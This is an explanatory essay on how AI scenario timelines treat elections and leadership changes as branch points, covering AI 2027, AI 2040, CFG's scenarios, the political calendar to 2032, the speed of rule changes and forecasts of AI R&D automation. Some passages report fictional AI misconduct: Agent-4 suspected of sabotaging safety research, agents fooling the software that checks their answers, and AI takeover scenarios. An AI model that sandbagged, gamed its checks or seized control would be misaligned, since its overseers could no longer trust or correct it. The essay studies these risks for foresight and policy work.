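# Elections and leadership transitions as branch points in AI scenario timelines

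## Scenario timelines, branch points and two kinds of leadership change

A scenario timeline is a dated account of how the future might unfold. Writers use it to explore possibilities and sometimes to predict. Those who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use scenario timelines to work out, by year or month, what may happen as AI systems become more capable and governments respond. Governments change hands during that time, so the writer has to decide who is in office at each stage. The story often branches at a known political date, such as the US presidential election of November 2028 or the Chinese Communist Party congress of 2027.

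The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military began using scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took them into business in the 1970s, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions of the term in the literature. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, compared claims of confusion over the term and thought the confusion exaggerated. On the common view, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future that takes account of outside forces and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A single dated story yields such a set only if it branches, which is why branch points matter.

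### Timelines, grids and forecasts

Bishop and colleagues distinguish scenarios that describe a future state of the world from scenarios that tell how the world gets there, which they call chain scenarios or future histories. A scenario timeline is a future history with dates. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who introduced scenarios, and his co-author Anthony Wiener defined the word "scenario" more narrowly in 1967. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, reports that Kahn and Wiener used it only for the course of events, with its key decisions and turning points, and called a picture of the final state an image of the future.

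Scenarios that describe a final state are often built from a grid. Nova (2006) relays one method in *How to build foresight scenarios*. Planners agree on the decision at issue, list the forces that affect it, set aside those whose course is already settled, and try to reduce the remaining uncertainties to two independent axes. Crossing the axes gives four cells, each the starting point for a different scenario. The grid does not give an order of events. If a cell combines strict regulation with a single dominant AI company, for example, the reader cannot tell which came first or who was president at the time. A timeline has to include both facts, so it can be wrong in more places.

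The two forms can be mixed. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, starts from two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. It then becomes a dated narrative with five core scenarios, each with two endings.

A forecast commits its author to an expected value or a probability. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gave the classic argument against relying on forecasts. Pierre Wack, who had led the planners of Shell's business environment group through the 1970s, argued that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will be much like today. They are right for as long as that holds, but they fail when a large shift is coming, which is when people most need them. CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it. AI 2027, by contrast, was its authors' best guess at the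 future, while *AI 2040*, from the same group, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation to governments.

### Where a story divides

A branch point is a moment when a scenario splits into two or more continuations. Bishop and colleagues explain the idea with a probability tree, in which every uncertain event is a fork and each arm has a probability. The chance of reaching a particular end is the product of the probabilities along the path.

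Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election. If candidate A wins, there is a 40% chance that the country will require licences for the most capable AI models by the end of 2030. If B wins, the chance is 10%. The tree then has four ends:

- A wins and licences follow: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- A wins and they do not: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- B wins and licences follow: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
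- B wins and they do not: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The four probabilities add up to 1, and the overall chance of licences is 0.20 + 0.05, or 25%. Prose scenarios branch in the same way, but without the numbers. CFG, for instance, gave related scenarios the same text until a distinctive event set them apart.

Many events change a scenario only briefly, because the possible continuations soon converge. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) assumes that imbalances of power between competitors normally even out over time, unless one competitor gains a lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others can catch up. Elections seem to work similarly. If events would push either winner towards the same AI policy within a year or two, the election makes little difference to how the scenario ends, however different the two candidates sounded.

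Branch points also differ in what settles them. Some depend on a decision by an actor, such as a company's board or a president. AI 2027 splits at a decision of this kind. These branch points are useful to readers who might influence the decision or one day have to make it.

Other branch points depend on a technical discovery rather than on anyone's decision. The clearest example is CFG's "Plateau" scenario. At the start of 2027, a fictional company named FrontierAI starts a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, using five times as much computing power as any previous public model. The two endings share the same history up to this point, including FrontierAI's decision, and differ only in how the training run turns out. In the first, the new model is only modestly better, AI shares plunge and investors leave. In the second, it works reliably over long tasks. Four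 months later a rival has a comparable model, which it releases for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have broken the safeguards and a wave of automated hacking begins. The branch points in Takahashi are also mostly technical, such as whether engineers can build machines that act without human instruction, and they have no dates.

The remaining kind is the political event, such as an election, a party congress, a coup or a death in office. An election is also a decision made by millions of people, but hardly any reader of an AI scenario can choose the result. For planning purposes it is therefore an outside event, like a discovery. An election that appears in a timeline is not necessarily a branch point. In the second ending of "Plateau", for example, a newly elected US president vows to stamp out AI-based crime, but the story does not branch there.

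### Predetermined elements

People know more about an election in advance than about most other uncertain events. In scenario planning, Wack called the knowable part of the future the "predetermined elements", which he defined as events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper basin of the Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, an observer can tell that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares another two days later.

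The words "or almost certainly will" in Wack's definition allow it to cover the holding of a future election. In *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, Burt and Wright quote a shorter version that excludes future elections because it covers only events that have already occurred. They trace predetermined elements to underlying structures in the system.

Practitioners have since accounted for scheduled events explicitly. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, published after the 2008 financial crisis, lists them as one of four kinds of predetermined outcome, along with demographic trends, economic action and reaction, and the reversal of unsustainable trends. Its example is American mortgages. Lenders sold record numbers of adjustable-rate loans in 2005 and 2006 with low introductory rates for three years, so a jump in repayments around 2008 was foreseeable. According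 to McKinsey, planners tend to miss such events because they fall outside the usual horizon of 12 to 18 months. It advises looking for events scheduled 24 to 60 months ahead.

An election fits this list only in part. With the mortgages, an analyst knew that repayments would rise but not when the markets would notice, whereas before an election the analyst knows the date but not the direction of the change. The standard recipe has planners sort their list into settled and unsettled items before they build anything, so it has no obvious place for an election, which is half predetermined and half uncertain. It makes sense to treat the vote and its result separately. The vote of November 2028 belongs in every branch of a timeline that runs past that month, including branches that divide over something else, but the winner's name belongs only in those branches where it changes what follows.

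Even a scheduled election can have outcomes that are hard to list in advance. *Election uncertainties, perishable scenarios and global implications*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade about the 2020 US election, says that an election normally has two possible outcomes. That year, the pandemic had complicated the voting and Donald Trump's threats had put the aftermath in doubt, which made several other outcomes possible.

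### Scheduled and unscheduled transitions

A scheduled transition is a possible change of leader on a date that law or custom fixes in advance. One example is the US presidential election of 7 November 2028. Federal law sets the day, and under the Constitution the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. Another is the Chinese party congress, which by custom meets every five years. The 2027 congress would count as a scheduled transition even if the current leader stayed in charge.

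An unscheduled transition is a change of leader whose date is not fixed in advance, such as one caused by death, resignation, removal, a coup or the collapse of a governing coalition. When an assassin killed President Kennedy on 22 November 1963, Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office the same afternoon, a year before the next election. A scenario writer can put a scheduled transition on its known date and argue about the result. An unscheduled one has a small chance of happening on any day, and no particular day is a good choice for it, which may be why it is easy to leave out.

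### The use and the danger of a known date

An election is a useful branch point because its date is known in advance, its result is public, and nearly everyone agrees on that result within days or weeks. A reader of a timeline that forks in November 2028 will therefore know soon after the vote which branch to follow. In Nova's recipe, planners look for early warning signs that a scenario has begun, and these usually require judgement. For example, people can argue for years about whether AI progress has slowed.

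Organisations can also prepare for elections. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for charities and foundations, published a scenario-planning guide that April, about seven months before the US election. It advised organisations to restate their long-term goals before the exercise and again as the election approached. From December 2026, the 2028 election is 23 months away and the inauguration nearly 26, so the change of president falls just inside the window in which McKinsey thinks planners are most likely to overlook a scheduled event. China's 2027 congress is close enough to include in an ordinary plan.

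The drawback is that election scenarios go out of date quickly. Esade describes them as very perishable, and CFG had to revise its own. It began work in August 2024, before the US presidential election, and updated its scenarios for Donald Trump's return before finalising the text in April 2025.

The more serious danger is that a writer picks a date because it is easy to see, even though little may depend on it. Wack criticised scenarios that merely set out the alternative results of obvious uncertainties, and the winner of the next election is one of the most obvious in politics. His own early attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two such uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios led to simplistic, contradictory strategies and did not help anyone decide.

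Shell's planners then mistimed a crisis by tying it to a scheduled date. The Teheran agreement, which set how much oil-producing governments took from each barrel, was due for renegotiation in 1975. In September 1972 Wack's team presented a group of scenarios in which oil supplies were disrupted, and it timed the disruption to coincide with the renegotiation. The crisis came in the autumn of 1973, with the oil embargo. The planners had understood the pressure well. They had studied the producing countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the income, so no country had a strong motive to pump as much as its customers wanted. They got the timing wrong because the renegotiation seemed a natural moment for the disruption. This is one case, told by Wack himself, so it can't show how often known dates mislead planners, but it does show that a team can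 identify the cause of a crisis correctly and still get the date wrong.

In 1973 the same planners used a technique that a timeline writer could borrow. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock had the same cause but came later, by five years in one and fifteen in the other. They used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

CFG avoided the problem by not branching on the election. Its team listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine. The 2024 US election was on the longer list, and the team expected the next administration's policies to be highly influential. But it dropped the election as an "upstream" driver, reasoning that a president would influence AI through other factors: export controls, the release of powerful models for anyone to download, and the chance that competition with China would turn into a race. The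 last two are close to factors that made the final nine. There is a good case for this choice, since it places the branch point at the thing that changes rather than at one of its several causes. The drawback is that the branch point no longer has a fixed date, which would have been the easiest thing for readers to check.

The invented tree above shows why the choice between the two approaches matters. If the chance of licences is 40% under one candidate and 10% under the other, a forecaster learns a good deal from the election result. If it were 25% under both, the overall chance of licences would be the same, but the forecaster would learn nothing about licences from the result, and a timeline that branched at the election would branch in the wrong place. A writer therefore has to ask how much knowing the winner would reduce uncertainty about AI policy. The writer also has to ask when an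 unscheduled event, such as a death, a resignation or a coup, deserves more of the story than a scheduled election.

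## How published AI scenarios use elections

The AI Futures Project's two published scenarios both include the 2028 US presidential election, but neither branches on it. The first branches about a year before the vote, and the second in the year after. In both, a few people who already hold office make the choice that determines which branch follows.

### A committee vote in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By autumn 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, controls much of the company's daily work, and some researchers suspect that it is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been sabotaging it. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo by these researchers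 to the *New York Times*. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company executives to jointly manage OpenBrain.

The story splits into two endings at this committee's decision, 13 months before the next presidential election. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

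AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. This process led to the race ending, and the slowdown ending was added afterward as a more hopeful continuation from roughly the same premises. A scenario written this way will branch on an election only if the story happens to need one.

The slowdown ending has chapters on the election, but by then the president has already made most of the decisions voters might have wanted a say in. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In February 2028 the president decides to try to defeat China outright instead of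 making a deal. By April OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every field. In July the United States and China agree on a treaty after all.

In the chapter "March 2028: Election Prep", the candidates make similar promises to help people who lose their jobs, be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and pursue some mix of safety and victory over China. The Oversight Committee argues over who may use OpenBrain's latest AI as a campaign adviser. Some members want the sitting government to be able to ask it which policies people want, since this would benefit the public too. Others point out that the same reasoning applies to the rival candidates. The members support different candidates, and none can get advice in secret because all can read the logs of every conversation with the AI. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly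 because any member could go to the press.

The vice president, who is running to succeed the president, trails badly in March, leads by five points in September after the treaty with China, and wins easily in November. AI policy heavily influences the election but changes little as a result of it.

The candidates do disagree about who should control the AIs. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control them, while the vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow. Near its end, *AI 2027* says the Oversight Committee could plausibly either give up its control of the AIs eventually or use it to end democracy. An opposition victory in 2028 would presumably have made the committee more likely to give up control. So there is a case for a branch at the election even in this story, though it would affect who controls the AIs and not how fast they improve.

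The slowdown ending also contains an unscheduled transition, which changes far more than the election does. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by democratic elections. The superintelligent AIs on both sides have been planning this for years.

The 2028 vote matters even less in the race ending, because the winner makes no difference if governments no longer control the AIs. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 podcast episode on the group's work, summarize the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

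Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, explained the approach in an interview with Lawfare, saying that AI becomes so important in the story that everything else "gets steamrolled". This assumes fast progress. OpenBrain goes from the committee's vote to superintelligence in about six months, less time than an American presidential campaign takes. With slower progress, the winner of an election would have years to change course, and the same approach might well put the branch point at the election.

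### A president's choice in 2029

The group's second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, allows more time. Its default date for automating AI research is 2030, so a president who takes office in January 2029 has about a year to act. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) examines the scenario's website, 90-page PDF and supplements as they stood on 4 October 2026. The date matters because the group keeps revising the text.

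The story has a chapter for each year, by Hamamoto's account. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. In the 2028 chapter, "AI on the Ballot", AI is the biggest issue of the election, and the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the entire US military budget. The next chapter is "Choose a Path". It is here that the story divides, according to which of five courses the president takes:

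- Plan A is a verified slowdown. The president proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and makers of chips declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All training of new models stops for a time, while existing models keep running. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research restarts in 2030, in the open, and the final climb to superintelligence waits until 2040.
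- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra time on safety. The president merges the main American projects into one, and by 2031 has to choose between handing over to the AIs and escalating towards war.
- Plan C is to spend the lead. The leading American company uses part of its head start to work on safety. A deal with China fails because the US won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and the pause is short.
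- Plan D is to race. Regulation is light, and companies go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.
- Plan S is a shutdown. The president seeks a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and China agrees.

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, wrote a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". It divides Plan C in two, with C+ for a version that also uses domestic regulation to buy time. These are its figures as Hamamoto found them in October:

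| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: spending the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: racing | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |
| S: shutdown | Part of "Other" | No figure | No figure |

The odds in the first column are ranges across five authors, not a single set of probabilities, so the low ends add up to 54% and the high ends to 125%. The other two columns are Lifland's medians for what would follow if a government attempted each plan from early 2029. A takeover here means AI systems with goals nobody intended seize control. Hamamoto gives one pair of figures for Plan B, although the supplement separately scores a version with physical attacks and one limited to cyber and supply-chain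 sabotage. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

All five authors think racing is the most likely course, with probabilities from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Thomas Larsen, who led the project). So they recommend a plan that they do not expect any government to follow. Kokotajlo defends this in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, saying it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. The authors recommend carrying out Plan A, and the events that follow in the story are their prediction of its effects.

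In July, Hamamoto gave 42% as the team's estimated chance of success, and corrected this in October. The 42% applies only if a government tries Plan A. Multiplying it by the 3–15% chance of that happening gives a 1–6% chance of a great future by that route, although this combines one author's estimate with the other authors' estimates.

Secondary accounts also differ on when the choice happens. SmarterX, summarizing a discussion with the commentator Paul Roetzer, describes the 2028 candidates as converging on competing plans. Voters would then choose between the plans, making the election the branch point. Hamamoto made a similar claim in July but now places the campaign in 2028 and the choice in 2029. Mowshowitz gives the same order, with candidates "throwing around bold agendas" before the vote and a president carrying one out afterwards. This order fits the chapter titles better.

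The 2028 election is therefore common to all five branches, which diverge over what the president does, whichever party has won. This suits a document meant to persuade, because its authors can give the same advice to any president. They have some reason to hope for readers in high office, since Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the earlier scenario.

To use the election itself as a branch point, a forecaster would need the odds of each plan under each possible winner, and the published odds aren't broken down this way. Even when an election comes shortly before a very important decision, knowing who won may do little to help a forecaster predict that decision. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one candidate had a 12% chance of choosing Plan A and the other a 6% chance, and that the second was correspondingly more likely to race. On Lifland's figures,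 the chance of avoiding a takeover would differ between the two by 0.06 × (0.72 − 0.25), or just under 3 percentage points, while the choice between Plan A and racing changes it by 47 points.

The authors also disagree about the 47 points. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Choosing Plan A over Plan D therefore raises that chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimate and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's.

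An earlier set of lettered plans gave politics a more direct part. Greenblatt (2025) ranked Plans A to E largely by the political will and institutional support for safety. Plan A required strong international cooperation and allowed ten years for a controlled transition. In Plan B the US government secured a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C a company had a lead of two to nine months. Plan D left safety work to a small team inside a company, and Plan E involved hardly any effort. Greenblatt's estimated risk of an AI takeover rose from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. An election fits this scheme fairly naturally because it can raise or lower political will even if no candidate has chosen a plan.

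The branch point could also come before November 2028. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, places the real choice in the party primaries, expecting both nominees to sound cautious about AI by the general election.

### Markets and technology as the turning point

Elections play an even smaller role in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the study that contains the "Plateau" scenario. CFG left the US election off its final list of factors, and the forces that shape "Plateau" are technical and financial. Developers run short of useful data. AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their answers instead of mastering the tasks. Private investors then stop funding very large training facilities, partly because geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty have made them wary.

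By 2029, CFG's story has reached one of two endings. In "A Bright Winter", a slower, more decentralised kind of AI brings resilience and wide access. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the new US president only reacts to a crime wave that has already begun.

New Consensus, an American think tank, has published a dated scenario in which a change of president is central. It opens in May 2029, just after President Kate Park's first 100 days in office. She campaigned during the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression. The AI bubble had collapsed, followed by mass layoffs and bank failures, in the hottest summer on record. Millions of people had also lost their jobs to AI systems that did the same work better and for almost nothing.

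The crash happens before the election that brings Park to power, and it explains much of why her first 100 days could be so remarkable. Anyone turning this into a branching timeline would have to ask what her opponent would have done in the same crisis. If any president would have had to take drastic measures, the crash is the better branch point. If only Park would have taken them, the election should be a second branch point, within the branch where the crash happens.

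### Objections to the politics

*AI 2040* has drawn more criticism for its politics than for its treatment of elections. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, admired the detail but objected that the scenario's political assumptions were not explicit. By 2028, the reader argued, the story needs political leaders to think about AI as people in AI safety do. They have to believe in a race to superintelligence and see AI policy as inseparable from relations with China. Politicians who treat the two as separate issues would see no obvious purpose in a deal with China over AI.

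This is a fair point about the story before the fork. If the winner of the 2028 election does not think in these terms, the president never chooses among the five plans, and Plan D happens by default. The scenario's own odds allow a substantial chance of that outcome.

The same reader asked why the government does not take over the AI companies. The public dislikes them, the Defense Production Act offers a legal basis, and candidates trying to outdo each other may prefer the simplest remedy. This objection is only partly right. In Plan B the president merges the major American projects into one under presidential control, and in *AI 2027* a president uses the same act against five companies. But the question remains a good one for Plan A, which relies on dozens of companies in many countries reaching the frontier.

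The scenario is hard to interpret partly because it presents a recommendation as a story. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. The president is the clearest example of the problem. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes the person who proposes the deal to China as a "hypothetical wise statesman president". The plan requires such a president, but the description gives no reason to expect that voters will elect one.

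Votes in other countries matter too. Under Plan A, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's machines or force their destruction, which is supposed to deter both from cheating. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, however good the economics. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard part of the problem, as long as the money works out. He adds that policies often look hopelessly naive until the reasons for them become compelling, as happened with lockdowns in 2020.

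The more serious electoral problem may come later, because Plan A has to last from 2029 to 2040, through the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. According to Hamamoto, Scott Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk and compares the deal with past agreements. Two nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. The US left the Iran deal in 2018, under a president who had campaigned against it. A candidate in 2032 could campaign against the AI deal, which would not yet exist in 2028, so the 2032 election is a stronger choice for a branch point than the one in the chapter "AI on the Ballot".

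Another reader asked whether the plan had to wait for 2028 and a president who took AI more seriously, or whether the authors meant to persuade Donald Trump. One author answered that Plan A probably won't happen on any schedule, because it depends on the US government deciding to change the status quo, but still favoured proposing it to the Trump administration and any later one.

Political will should grow as AI has larger effects on the world, which favours starting the deal later. But the time available may be short, and secret projects become much more dangerous if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate its own development. The story starts the deal a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research, and the author thought an earlier start would be even better.

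The team has since acted on that view. In August 2026 it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, saying it may be good to start there and expand to international coordination later. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The choice falls in 2029 because of the date the authors chose for the coding milestone. A forecaster who expects that milestone sooner would have to give the choice to the president now in office.

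### The forks side by side

| Scenario | Fork or turning point | Date | Who decides | Role of elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Slow down or carry on with Agent-4 | October 2027 | A committee of officials and company executives | The 2028 vote comes after the fork, and a treaty on AI helps the vice president win it |
| *AI 2040*, in Hamamoto's account | Choice among five plans | 2029 | The US president | AI dominates the 2028 campaign, which all five branches share |
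| CFG's "Plateau" | Success or failure of a large training run | Early 2027 | Nobody; the result is technical | Not a driver; a new US president reacts to events in one ending |
| New Consensus | Collapse of the AI bubble | By the 2028 campaign | Investors and markets | The vote brings in the president whose programme the story describes |

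## The political calendar to 2032 and who is in office when AI milestones arrive

*AI 2040* leaves its central choice to the president who takes office in January 2029. The scenario depends on AI not having automated its own development by then. To judge how likely that is, a writer needs a calendar of scheduled transitions and a forecast of when the milestone will arrive. The calendar is easier to produce, but it must include more than election days.

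### Four dates for each event

A change of leader affects policy in stages. The public learns who won, the winner takes office, the first policy step follows, and later a new rule starts to bind companies. The policy lag, which is the time from the change of leader until a changed rule takes effect, can be hours or years.

| Event | Result public | Office changes hands | First policy step | A new rule could bind |
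|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | November 2026 | 3 January 2027 | January 2027 (bills and hearings) | On the date a new law sets, if the law survives a possible veto |
| Governor of California | November 2026 | 4 January 2027 | The same day, by executive order | 1 January 2028 for most laws passed in 2027 |
| President of France | 25 April or 2 May 2027, after a run-off | By 14 May 2027 | May 2027 | Within weeks for a decree, years for an EU law |
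| 21st Chinese party congress | Probably October or November 2027 | Party posts at once, state posts in March 2028 | At once, by party directive | Early 2028, at the pace regulators kept in 2023 |
| US president | Within days of 7 November 2028 | 20 January 2029 | The same day | The same day for a repealed executive order, 2030 or later for most new agency rules |
| European Parliament and Commission | June 2029 for Parliament | July 2029 for Parliament, November or December for the Commission | Around the end of 2029 | 2031 or later for a major new law |
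| 22nd Chinese party congress | Probably October or November 2032 | Party posts at once, state posts in March 2033 | At once, by party directive | Early 2033 |

The American dates are the firmest. The US Constitution fixes the date of the presidential inauguration and starts each new Congress on 3 January. California's constitution starts a governor's term on the Monday after 1 January, which is 4 January in 2027.

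The French constitution requires the presidential vote to be held 20 to 35 days before the sitting president's powers expire. Emmanuel Macron's term ends on 13 May 2027, so the first round has to fall on Sunday 11 or 18 April, with any run-off two weeks later. European Parliament elections are held in the same part of June by default, which would put the next one on 7–10 June 2029, although member governments can change the dates.

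China's dates are the least fixed. The Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, chooses the opening day of each party congress. The last five congresses opened between 15 October and 8 November. In 2017 and 2022, the leadership announced the date at the end of August, about seven weeks ahead.

A full calendar to 2032 would also include the US midterm elections on 5 November 2030, another French presidential election in spring 2032 and the US presidential election on 2 November 2032. The US presidential election should fall within weeks of the 22nd Chinese Communist Party congress. The United States and China could therefore both change leaders between October 2032 and March 2033, which would be an awkward time for any agreement between them.

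### How quickly each system can change a rule

A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. Putting a new obligation on companies takes longer. A federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final text, and a major rule usually can't take effect for another 60 days. Even a quick rulemaking takes about a year, and a court may then suspend the rule. Withdrawing a finished rule generally requires the same procedure. A timeline in which a new president both revokes an order and sets up a licensing system in January 2029 is therefore wrong about the licensing system, which would take much longer.

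The Congress that meets in January 2027 can hold hearings and pass bills immediately, but until January 2029 its bills need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law. California's new governor needs only the state legislature's agreement to enact a law. The previous governor signed a law on the transparency of frontier AI developers on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

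After the 2024 European Parliament election, the new European Commission took nearly six months to start work. Voting ended on 9 June, Parliament re-elected Ursula von der Leyen as Commission president on 18 July, and her new team took office on 1 December. In the US, 74 days separate the 2028 election from the inauguration. Any new EU law would take longer still, because the Commission has to propose it and both Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have to agree to it.

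The EU's AI Act shows how long it can take for a new administration's AI law to bind companies. Ursula von der Leyen first took office as Commission president on 1 December 2019. Her Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, five years and eight months after she took office. If the next Commission starts in December 2029 and works at that pace, its first big AI law will begin to bind companies in August 2035.

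The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once the computation used to train it passes a threshold, which the Commission can change without new legislation. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. A Commission that starts in December 2029 could therefore tighten or loosen the rule during 2030. A change of government in a large member state can affect EU law sooner than the European election does, because the new ministers vote in the Council. France's election is in 2027, two years before the European one.

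China's regulators can move the fastest. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on 15 August. The timing was unrelated to a party congress. Congresses largely ratify earlier choices. Senior leaders settle most of the appointments beforehand, and delegates elect the Central Committee from a list only slightly longer than the number of seats. Technology plans appear in five-year plans and in the decisions of Central Committee meetings between congresses.

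Much about a Chinese congress is therefore decided before it opens, though outsiders may not know what was decided. In 2022 many foreign observers were surprised when the premier, Li Keqiang, lost his seat on the Central Committee at 67, an age at which custom would have let him stay. A scenario writer can reasonably place the decision in the months before the congress and its discovery on the closing day, as separate events, though readers can check only the second date.

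### Rules finished late in a US term

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, US agencies must send each finished rule to Congress, which can cancel it by passing a joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. Presidents seldom sign resolutions that cancel their own agencies' rules, so the act matters most just after the White House changes parties.

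Congress normally has about 60 working days to use the fast procedure to overturn a rule. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in the session, the next session gets a fresh period, which starts on its 15th working day. Because Congress sits irregularly in an election year, this look-back period can cover five months or more. The cut-off fell in June in 2016 and in August in 2020 and 2024. Nobody can calculate the 2028 cut-off exactly until Congress adjourns, so a cautious agency would aim to finish its rules by May.

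Congress had cancelled only one rule in this way before 2017. In the first months of that year it cancelled 14 from the end of the Obama administration, and in 2021 it cancelled three from the end of Trump's first term. After a cancellation, the agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law allows it. If an agency finished a licensing rule for frontier AI in October 2028 and the next Congress cancelled it, the government could have fewer options than if the agency had never issued the rule.

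For rulemaking, the current presidential term therefore effectively ends between May and August 2028, before the November election. An agency that needs 18 months to write a rule and wants to finish by May 2028 would have had to start by November 2026, while one that needs 12 months has until May 2027 to start. The Congressional Review Act does not apply to laws passed by Congress or to executive orders, and it poses little danger to agency rules if the same party keeps the White House.

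### Forecasts of AI R&D automation

The most important milestone in these scenarios is AI R&D automation, the point at which AI systems can do essentially all the work of AI research and development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this milestone was the end of 2028 when he recorded an interview in late July 2026.

In the transcript of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives two of the trends behind his estimate. The first is the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, which grew exponentially for years in measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, until the systems became too good for its test. The second is revenue. He did not expect Anthropic's growth to continue at its recent pace, but even OpenAI's slower rate of about threefold a year would bring revenue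 to the level he associates with human-level AI by the early 2030s. In *AI 2040*, AI agents in 2028 still can't do all of the coding without people, and he told the interviewer that reality would probably move a bit faster.

His colleagues forecast later dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave forecasts for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In an August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, another co-author of *AI 2040*, gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

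*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts slower progress still. Its milestone is "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. The post gives this a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. It also reports forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median of early 2030 for a comparable milestone. Its main reason for caution is that AI systems are still poor at judging which research ideas to pursue, and are improving at this more slowly than at other skills. Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, works at Redwood, so this forecast is not fully independent of the others.

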